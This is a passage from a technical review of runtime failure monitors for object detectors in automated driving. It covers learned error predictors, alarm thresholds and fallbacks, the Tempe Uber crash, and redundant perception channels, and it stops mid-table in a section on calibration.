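An imitator can still help engineers before the system goes into operation. For example, a tree might contain the branch "if the figure is less than 40 pixels tall and the image is dark, the output is 'no person'". The tree contains no information about the correct answer, but an engineer who knows that people walk at night will recognise this rule as a fault. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity separately for each leaf, the end point of a branch, as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output there. A leaf fidelity of 0.95 therefore means that the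 detector agrees with the tree on an estimated 95% of the inputs that reach that leaf, whether or not their shared output is correct.

A tree can describe unreliability directly if developers train it on whether the model's output was correct. The uncertainty wrapper, described in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), uses such a tree, with conditions such as rain or a dirty lens as inputs. The tree divides the operating conditions into groups with similar error rates, and developers then estimate each group's rate on separate data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) applies the method to a traffic-sign classifier, where each leaf has at least 200 samples and an error bound at 99.9% confidence. At that confidence, the usual binomial calculation gives an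 upper bound of about 3.4% even for a leaf with no errors in 200 samples.

Readable conditions may not contain enough information to predict errors. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes decision trees trained to predict whether a video system would count correctly, too low or too high, using average colour, brightness and the share of edges in the image. The trees fitted the training data reasonably well but did no better than chance on new data, even from the same scene. They were ten levels deep, which allows up to 1,024 leaves, enough to memorise many accidental patterns.

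Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used fuzzy rules instead of a tree. Their monitor receives eight descriptions of each image: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether the image is blurred or low in contrast. The training label records whether YOLOv5 missed an object. The algorithm groups similar conditions around typical examples, called prototypes. The membership of conditions o in the group with prototype p is:

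μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Membership in a group is 1 at its prototype and falls to 0.5 at a distance of σ, the group's spread. Each group has a rule that predicts whether detection will be reliable. The algorithm formed ten groups from 6,127 driving images in the BDD100K dataset and marked two as unreliable. One contained very dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained certain overcast daytime images of city streets. Salvi and colleagues turned these two groups into exclusions in a written operational design domain.

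The rules were of little use as a runtime monitor. The table shows the results on new images from that domain, counting a missed object of any kind as an error.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

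The fuzzy monitor rejected only about 4% of the images in which the detector missed something and 2.5% of the others. When Salvi and colleagues counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead, the monitor's safety gain was zero. They attribute the low gain to the exclusions, which had already removed the worst conditions. But the detector still missed something in about 41% of the remaining images, so the monitor had many misses left to catch. The comparison between monitors is also rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

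The rules are more convincing as a description of where the detector is weak. Even for that purpose, a car would need another source for the weather, scene and time of day, which came from human annotations.

### How Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction works

Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), a monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the internal features of two neural networks instead of readable rules. One is the primary detector, YOLOv8. The other is DINO, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks) that learned from images without labels.

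Zimmermann and colleagues labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and safe otherwise. A person counted as detected if a predicted box had a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference box. An image in which YOLOv8 missed one of twenty people therefore got the same label as one in which it missed the only person.

For each image, the monitor goes through these steps:

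1. It takes YOLOv8's features at three resolutions. The finest grid has 80 by 80 cells and serves for small objects, and the coarsest has 20 by 20.
2. It takes DINO's summary of the whole image, a list of 768 numbers.
3. It merges the three sets of YOLOv8 features and combines them with DINO's summary through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one set of features select relevant information from another.
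4. Two small networks convert the merged features and DINO's summary into vectors of 64 numbers each, e₁ and e₂.
5. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

A small angle gives a value near 1 and means "safe". During training, the monitor converts s into a probability that the image is unsafe, p = (1 − s)/2, and minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

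L = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen, and training updates only the layers that combine and compare their features. It reduces the angle between the vectors for safe images and increases it for unsafe ones. The angle is therefore a learned failure score rather than a measure of disagreement between two independent networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor on 90% of the 64,115 COCO training images with people. They used the other 10% to set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe images. The threshold was 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of about 32.5 degrees.

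### What the increase from 64.3% to 84.5% means

KGFP's test set had 2,693 COCO images with 10,777 people. YOLOv8's recall rose from 64.3% over all images to 84.5% over those the monitor accepted, but this rise depends heavily on which images the monitor rejects. For example, if a detector finds the only person in each of nine photographs and one of the eleven people in a tenth, its recall is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Rejecting the crowded photograph raises recall to 9 out of 9, while rejecting one of the others lowers it to 9 out of 19.

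Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images KGFP rejected in total, but their figures imply that the rejected images contain at least 24% of the people in the test set. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all the people and 84.5% of those in accepted images. The people it found in accepted images cannot outnumber all the people it found, so accepted images contain at most 0.643/0.845, or 76%, of the people. The true share in rejected images is probably higher than 24%, because this limit assumes that YOLOv8 found nobody in them.

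KGFP separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929. Three methods that measure how unusual YOLOv8's features are scored between 0.525 and 0.543, close to guessing, because most misses in COCO occur in ordinary images. Some of KGFP's success may come from detecting crowds, since a photograph with many people is more likely to contain at least one miss. None of the baselines tests for this, although a monitor that counted YOLOv8's boxes would be easy to add.

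The angle contributes little. When an ordinary classification layer replaced it, recall among accepted images was 83.7% instead of 84.5%, and the average on unfamiliar images did not change. A classifier trained on the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so YOLOv8's features contribute substantially. DINO's contribution is less clear because the paper does not compare KGFP with a monitor trained on the same labels and only YOLOv8's features.

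### Results on drawings, toys and bad weather

Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same monitor and threshold to COCO-O, a collection of images in six unfamiliar styles or conditions. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 detected in the images each monitor accepted. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features, and ViM measures how far the features depart from their usual pattern.

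| Images | No monitor | KGFP | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO test images | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Average of the six COCO-O sets | 29.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

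KGFP has the best average, but it leads KNN by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 19.4 on COCO. Measuring unfamiliarity alone works better than KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which reports 85% recall for new visual domains as well.

KGFP raised recall by 5.3 points on the weather images, which matter most for driving, compared with 20.2 points on ordinary images. YOLOv8 still missed 28.6% of the people in the weather images that KGFP accepted.

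KGFP accepted cartoons in which YOLOv8 had missed 81% of the people, which shows that trained networks still produce two vectors pointing in similar directions for many unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected such images to drive the vectors apart. Random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.125 of zero, so a threshold of 0.843 would reject almost all of them.

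### Monitoring several layers and several frames

Other monitors use only the detector's own activations. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averaged the activations of each of four backbone layers over the whole image and trained a small network to weight the layers. The label was again whether the detector had missed any object, here a vehicle or a person. On KITTI, the AUROC was 0.912 for the DETR detector and 0.842 for Faster R-CNN; on the more varied BDD100K, it was 0.805 and 0.716. For Faster R-CNN, the most useful layer differed between the two datasets, so the best weighting for one kind of road may not suit another.

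A higher AUROC did not guarantee a better alarm. At its chosen threshold, the new monitor failed to flag 21% of the KITTI frames in which DETR missed an object, while an older method with a lower AUROC failed to flag 6%.

A monitor may recognise a pedestrian gradually disappearing behind a parked van better from several frames than from one. In October 2026, Yatbaz and colleagues published TRIM, which follows the activations of the LiDAR-based detector CenterPoint over time. For each channel of a layer, it calculates the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses these five statistics from 384 channels across two early layers, or 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then processes four frames covering 1.5 seconds. It is trained to predict whether CenterPoint missed a road user in the corridor ahead of the car.

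Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the share of frames without a miss that triggered an alarm fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. The next table gives the results as frame counts, based on 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without.

| Frames with a miss that TRIM catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
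|---|---|---|
| 459 (50%) | about 1,220 | 27% |
| 734 (80%) | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 826 (90%) | about 3,270 | 20% |
| 872 (95%) | about 3,870 | 18% |

Because 15% of all frames contain a miss, alarms on randomly selected frames would be correct 15% of the time. Even the strictest setting here does not quite double that rate. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM as one source of evidence among several, not as an alarm by itself. The network that processes the four frames takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the extraction of the activations.

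TRIM can also predict failures shortly before they happen. A three-layer version had an AUROC of 0.697 for misses half a second later, about the same as for the current frame, and 0.668 for misses 2.5 seconds later. This may be partly because a pedestrian the detector misses now is likely to be missed half a second later too.

### Training on deliberately degraded images

Good detectors fail rarely in easy conditions, so developers may have few failures to learn from. A group led from the University of York creates more by damaging the images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, tested the idea on a network that classifies speed-limit signs. They added haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

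x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the haze leaves the image unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the haze colour is left. The researchers combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur and applied all 25 combinations to 4,110 images. They labelled each image by the sign classifier's accuracy on the whole set under the same combination. Accuracy above 70% meant normal driving, 40% to 70% meant reduced speed, and below 40% meant ending automated driving. A second network learned to assign images to these three bands and was right 92% of the time.

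This is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 of the 25 combinations belonged to the top band, so a monitor that always predicted normal driving would have been right 60% of the time. Vardal and colleagues also split the degraded images randomly between training and test sets. Most test images therefore had differently degraded copies in the training set, and the test contained no new type or level of damage. The monitor predicts the classifier's average performance in such conditions, but cannot detect whether the classifier has misread a particular sign.

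In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) applied the approach to an object detector. They degraded COCO photographs in 17 ways, including noise, blur, weather and compression, and measured how YOLOv10's recall, precision and false detections changed with the confidence threshold. Their monitor estimates these curves from the detector's features for one image. Its average error on the precision-recall curve was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a fixed average over all conditions.

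The system can use the estimate to change the detector's threshold as well as to trigger an alarm. The best threshold was about 0.27 for clean images but 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones, where the detector may give a person only a very low score. When the monitor chose the threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.660 over all conditions. A single threshold tuned on clean images gave 0.641, and the best possible threshold for each condition gave 0.662. The monitor therefore achieved most of the available improvement, which was only 0.021.

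### What monitors inherit from their training failures

An error predictor learns from the failures its developers recorded, which depend on the images, the annotations and the matching rule. If the annotators and the detector both missed a distant pedestrian, the image is labelled "safe", and the monitor learns to accept similar scenes. Keser and Knoll found false alarms on images with missing annotations and suggest that their monitor was revealing gaps in the labels. But in their examples the detector had found the unlabelled vehicles and bicycle, so an alarm about a missed object was still wrong.

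The choice of training images also matters, because a detector usually makes fewer errors on images it was trained on, and those errors may differ from the ones it makes on new images. Zimmermann and colleagues took both their labels and their threshold from images on which YOLOv8 had been trained. Keser and Knoll avoided this problem by collecting failures on images held out from the detector's training. TRIM may have the same problem, since its training scenes come from the part of nuScenes that developers normally use to train detectors.

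Different detectors also fail under different conditions. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added controlled fog, darkness, rain and snow to KITTI images and mapped the conditions in which each of three detectors reached an F1 score of 0.65. YOLO11s was the best of the three on clear images, but in one combination of fog and darkness it was the only one that scored below 0.65. When Li and colleagues used another detector's map to predict whether a detector would reach that score, the error rate rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. A monitor that has learned one detector's failures may therefore need retraining if the detector is replaced, and perhaps after a software update.

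### Whether a frozen foundation model adds independence

A foundation model such as DINO is trained on different images and for a different purpose than the detector, and its weights stay frozen, so the detector's annotations cannot distort its features. It may therefore represent a half-hidden person whom YOLOv8 treats as background. But DINO depends on the same camera as the detector. In KGFP it also receives a smaller copy of the image, 518 pixels wide instead of 640, and condenses it into a single summary that may retain little information about a distant pedestrian. The layers that interpret this summary are trained on YOLOv8's recorded failures, so they may not recognize kinds of failure missing from that record.

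DINO may also fail to recognise bad conditions. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used frozen models to distinguish ordinary driving images from unfamiliar ones. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary images. With the version of DINO used in KGFP, the monitor also accepted 53% or 68% of real rain images and 43% or 48% of snow images, depending on the statistical method. With one version of CLIP, it accepted at most 26% of the rain images and 5% of the snow images. The study tested for unusual images, not missed people, but it shows that the choice of foundation model can matter a great deal in bad weather.

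Li and colleagues used the foundation model DINOv2, a successor to DINO, to predict from a clear image how a detector would perform on the same view in fog, darkness and rain. They had already measured the detector on similar views from the same drive. The predictions were correct for 78% of the weather settings, and for 82% after four measurements on the new view. DINOv2 helps to find comparable scenes, but all the information about the detector's weaknesses comes from tests of that detector.

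A monitor can be trained without any record of the detector's failures. Keser and colleagues fitted one to ordinary images from Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets, and used it to filter images of Indian roads for three networks that assign a class to every pixel. All three networks were more accurate on the images it kept, although the monitor had no information about any of them. For one network, the mean IoU rose from 43.6% on all images to 44.7% on the most familiar three quarters, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The system had to reject 75% of the images to achieve the full gain of 5.8 points.

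## From disagreement to alarm and fallback

Before acting on a mismatch between two object lists, a monitored system can check whether the object matters, whether the disagreement is large enough and whether it lasts. These checks can keep the system from braking when the detectors disagree about a car parked in a side street, or disagree for only a tenth of a second. Each check removes false alarms, but it can also remove or delay a correct alarm.

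### Is the object in the way?

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) compares detectors only inside a Safe Zone, an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. A LiDAR usually has a longer range and a wider field of view than a camera, so comparing complete lists of detected objects would produce many mismatches over objects that only one sensor can see, and many others over objects too far away to matter.

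The zone has to grow quickly with speed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 55 metres from 100 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes.

A zone based only on the car's own motion can leave out people who are about to enter it. A pedestrian 2 metres outside the zone who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s enters it after 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres. A wider zone would include this pedestrian, but also everyone waiting at the kerb.

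### Setting the threshold

Inside the Safe Zone, Aslam and colleagues compare each object's class, distance and box size. They take the permitted differences from a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which car engineers rate the possible consequences of a failure.

A learned monitor's threshold sets the balance between catching misses and raising false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the four-frame version of TRIM caught 66% of the frames with a miss and falsely flagged 37% of the others. The single-frame version caught 74% and falsely flagged 47%. As Yatbaz and colleagues point out, the two versions are at different points on their trade-off curves, so these figures alone do not show which is better.

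The same threshold can also behave differently after retraining. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the four-frame version three times with different random seeds, and the share of misses it caught at a threshold of 0.5 had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Developers therefore need to set the threshold again for each trained copy. Changing the threshold does not help if the monitor has to catch nearly every miss, because at 99% recall every version falsely flagged at least 92% of the frames in which the detector had missed nothing.

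### Waiting for a second and third alarm

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured false alarm rates of 0.4% to 1% per frame for a LiDAR monitor in a simulated car. At 10 frames a second, that is 144 to 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average.

A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. That would mean about one such run every 28 hours.

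But false alarms in successive frames are not independent. At 50 km/h a car moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so the branch or cloud of spray that caused one false alarm is usually still there in the next frame. Suppose the overall rate stays at 1%, but a false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 360 false alarms then form 72 runs averaging five frames, and 64% of the runs last at least three frames.

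| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, grouped frames | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 72 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.036 | 46 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 10 | practically none | 10 | 0.9 s | 12.5 m |
| 35 | practically none | 0.036 | 3.4 s | 47 m |

If false alarms come in groups, the system would have to wait for 35 alarms in a row to reach the same rate that three in a row would give if frames were independent. By then the car would have travelled 47 metres. The 80% figure is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the real value on long road recordings.

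The delay is longer if the monitor catches a real miss in only some frames. Suppose it catches a missed pedestrian in 60% of frames, independently. It then needs nine frames on average to produce three alarms in a row, compared with fewer than two for a single alarm, and the vehicle travels about 10 metres further during the extra frames. Accepting any three alarms within five frames is faster, and would trigger a response to the pedestrian within half a second 68% of the time, compared with 39% for three in a row. It would also raise about six times as many false alarms, if frames are independent.

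How long a system can wait depends on its task. An extra second is usually acceptable for a fire alarm but not for a car. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a camera system that detects fire, smoke and other events. Alarms based on single frames made the system unusable, so it confirms an event only after overlapping boxes have appeared in several consecutive frames.

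A car may tolerate a short series of misses because its tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, stores their earlier positions. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues used, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A monitor that waits for three alarms could still act before the tracker loses the stopped car. The tracker does not help with a pedestrian whom the detector has missed from the start, because it has no earlier position to use.

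A monitor can also take several frames as input instead of counting alarms. When Yatbaz and colleagues extended the three-layer version of TRIM from one frame to eight, the false alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 82.6% to 77.4%. The gain is small for 3.5 seconds of data, perhaps because successive frames contain much the same information.

### Choosing the fallback

The best action depends on how far away the object is and how reliable the alarm is.

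| Action | Benefit if the alarm is correct | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | The car stops from 50 km/h in about 14 m | The car behind may hit it |
| Slow to 30 km/h | Braking distance falls to about 5 m | The journey takes longer |
| Accept the objects on both lists | The planner can brake for the object or steer around it | The car reacts to a ghost |
| Hand over to a person | The person can judge the scene | The person may learn to ignore alarms |
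| Switch to another channel | The car can keep driving | The car relies on weaker perception |

Terrosi and colleagues note that when automated test cars brake hard, other vehicles often hit them from behind. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which an Uber test vehicle was driving itself. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, although the agency does not attribute these crashes to unnecessary braking. Slowing down gradually is therefore a better response to a doubtful alarm than braking hard, if the object is still far enough away.

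Accepting every object on either list, as Intel's monitor does, avoids a sudden stop and leaves the response to the planner. However, an object found only by a geometric surrogate has no class, and the planner must still predict how it might move.

Handing control to a person takes time. On the Tempe trip described below, an Uber operator took control three seconds after an alert that the system was switching off. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. A handover can work when fog is thickening or the car is about to leave the mapped area, but it is too slow for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The remote operators in Aslam and colleagues' design, who can stop a car or drive it from a control centre, have the same limitation. They are more useful once the car has stopped and cannot determine how to continue.

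Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* that the options also differ between industries. A car can ignore an uncertain reading of a traffic sign if it gets a clear one soon enough. Railway systems exchange data in fixed cycles and treat a component that sends nothing for many cycles as broken. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it has to keep operating after the monitor rejects an output.

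### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam and colleagues combine two monitors with several fallbacks. The Function Monitor compares the objects that several neural detectors report inside the Safe Zone. If one detector deviates too much from the others, a voter excludes it and the car continues with the rest. The Anomaly Monitor uses neural networks to estimate whether the scene resembles the training data. If it does not, the system switches to a channel without neural networks. This channel clusters LiDAR points and classifies the clusters by shape and size, with rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can also make an emergency stop.

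The voter, like any majority vote, could exclude the only detector that found a pedestrian. To protect against misses, the system would at least have to slow down when only one detector reports an object in the Safe Zone.

The researchers tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. Because the car had only two detectors, one camera-based and one LiDAR-based, a disagreement left no majority to follow and led to an emergency stop. In one test they put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera-based detector classified it as a truck, the LiDAR-based detector assigned it no class, and the car stopped when the box entered the Safe Zone.

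In the other test, a person lay on the road. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the detector on the recorded scene. After that, the detector recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The test does not show that the detector would recognise someone else lying on a different road. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and report no miss or false alarm rates. They have not yet tested the switch to the channel without neural networks.

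### Rejecting uncertain answers

Better measurements of rejection exist for image classifiers. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, built a cascade of three classifiers for German road signs. Before each classifier, a separate network called a meta-classifier estimates whether that classifier will be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the classifier answers. Otherwise the image goes to the next stage, and the cascade rejects any image that remains after the third. The second and third classifiers train only on images that the earlier stages passed on.

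The test set had 12,630 images of 43 kinds of sign.

| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 6,658 | 700 | 5,272 |
| Second classifier | 1,148 | 161 | 3,963 |
| Third classifier | 288 | 142 | 3,533 (rejected) |
| Whole cascade | 8,094 (64.1%) | 1,003 (7.9%) | 3,533 (28.0%) |

Used alone, the first classifier got 62.5% of the images right. The cascade added few correct answers but gave far fewer wrong ones, so most of its benefit came from rejecting images. Of the 3,533 images it rejected, the first classifier would have misclassified 2,596 and got 937 right. When Aldomà and colleagues made the cascade classify every image, it got 67.3% right.

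The third stage contributed little. It classified 430 images and got a third of them wrong, so a cautious designer might reject these images too. The road sign classifiers were also very small networks, and better classifiers would leave fewer errors for the cascade to reject.

Khokhar and colleagues tested rejection more widely, on tabular data as well as images. Their monitor, SPROUT, treats the classifier as a black box, needing its output but no access to its internal workings. SPROUT calculates several measures of uncertainty, such as how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities and whether other classifiers agree. Another model, trained on earlier errors, uses these measures to decide whether to reject the classifier's answer.

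The researchers tested SPROUT on images with six common networks and four datasets, always using a dataset that its rejection model had not been trained on. With AlexNet on food photographs, the share of all images that received a wrong answer fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. SPROUT rejected almost all errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but only a few on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. A developer can't assume that a rejection model will work as well on a new task.

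Agreement with the other networks was the most useful measure for images, accounting for 48% of the total importance in the rejection model. This supports using ensembles, but running the extra networks made classification about five times slower.

Both studies concern classification, where the model gives an answer for every image and the monitor can accept or reject it. A detector that misses a pedestrian may output nothing for the monitor to reject, so the results are weak evidence of how many missed objects a monitor would find.

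### When a better controller weakens the monitor

Developers might hope to test a monitor once and keep using it while they improve the system it monitors. If the main system causes r crashes per kilometre by itself and the monitor prevents a share c of them, called its coverage, the crash rate with the monitor is:

r × (1 − c)

If c stayed the same, every improvement in r would make the car safer. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with a neural network that drove the car directly from sensor data. They saved five versions of the network during training and ran each in 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the recorded drives with a LiDAR monitor that could brake during the last two seconds before a crash, using the same monitor for all five versions.

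The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had trained for longer.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

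With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the network caused 26% fewer crashes than an earlier version when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more when both ran with it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and that the remaining dangers were harder for the monitor too. A developer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had not changed would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

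Every version was still safer with the monitor than without it, and the small difference in normal traffic could be due to chance. The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and the researchers trained it only once. They present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their set-up also excluded crashes caused by false alarms.

The same could happen with a detector. If it learns from new training data to find the pedestrians that its monitor used to catch, the monitor will also miss most of the pedestrians that the detector still misses. Developers therefore need to test the detector and monitor together after every update.

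### The brakes that were switched off in Tempe

The NTSB's report on the 2018 crash in Tempe shows that the later steps can fail even when the sensors detect the object. The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Even with Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 41 metres. It did not brake for her because it repeatedly predicted that she would stay out of its path.

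Each time the software reclassified her as a vehicle, bicycle or unknown object, it discarded the record of her movement. At every change but the last, it also initially treated her as stationary. A monitor that counts consecutive alarms could make the same mistake by restarting the count whenever an object's label changes. Matching alarms by position, as the surveillance system does, avoids this problem.

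The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from the pedestrian. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it feared false alarms. Uber meant the delay to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator was looking down and got no alert when the delay began. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² straight away would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

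The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system with its own sensors, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

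Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, because braking gave the pedestrian time to leave the car's path, and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, they suggest that an independent system could have helped if Uber and Volvo had solved the radar conflict and decided which system controlled the brakes. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

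### Vehicles with two channels

Some companies now design cars with two complete perception systems. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives using only cameras and one that uses only radar and LiDAR. The company's design for a production vehicle combines both systems, with the camera system as the main one. Its driver-assistance product, SuperVision, uses technology from the camera system.

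Mobileye states that testing each channel separately takes only tens of thousands of hours of driving data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. Elsewhere it puts the second figure at millions of hours, so these numbers are rough. The reduction depends on the channels failing independently. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If the second channel also fails in just 1% of the hours in which the first one does, both fail together once in a million hours. Separate tests cannot reveal this overlap, and Cao and colleagues found considerable overlap between the failures of camera and LiDAR detectors.

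Two channels also need a rule for choosing which to follow. Mobileye explains that a majority vote may not produce a decision, because three systems may propose turning left, turning right and going straight. In its alternative, a primary system proposes an action, a guardian checks it, and a fallback system takes over if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye states that if each part fails independently with probability at most ε, the overall error is of order ε².

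This can be worked out exactly for parts that each fail with probability ε. The combination fails if any two of the three parts fail:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it;
- the guardian wrongly rejects a good proposal and the fallback is wrong;
- the guardian correctly rejects a bad proposal and the fallback is wrong.

The probabilities of these cases add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the same error rate as a majority vote among three systems. With ε = 1%, the result is 0.03%. But if the guardian accepts 30% of the primary's errors because the same scenes are difficult for both, those errors alone give a rate of 0.3%, ten times higher.

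NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The main driving system is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, and a separate "classical" system runs beside it as a safety check. NVIDIA calls the car's driver assistance "Level 2++", and at Level 2 the driver remains responsible. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, also describes parallel systems in the new S-Class. Mercedes-Benz, NVIDIA and Uber plan to use that car for driverless taxis.

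Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA the best performer of 2025. The award covers the safety of the whole vehicle, including its ability to avoid accidents, but does not measure how often the classical system catches the neural network's errors or intervenes unnecessarily. Mobileye's figures for validation hours likewise describe what its design should make possible, and are not measurements of how often its two channels fail together.

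## What happens to these monitors when conditions change

A monitor tested on clear days may behave differently in fog, at another airport or with unfamiliar objects. The primary detector may make more errors, and the monitor's signal might not rise with them. Developers normally set the alarm threshold on ordinary data, so in new conditions the monitor may reject nearly every image or hardly any.

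Suppose a monitor's threshold rejects 5% of the images that a detector handles correctly in clear weather. If fog raises the monitor's score on every image by the same amount, the monitor may reject 90% of the images the detector handles correctly and 95% of those it gets wrong, so it barely separates the two groups any more. A monitor can also become weaker even if no model changes, because hard objects become more common, as in the earlier calculation.

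### Classifiers on distorted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared methods of measuring uncertainty in classifiers. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Their ensemble had ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

One of their measures was the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

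ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 5 percentage points on average. The table gives the median and 75th percentile over all 80 distorted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
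|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
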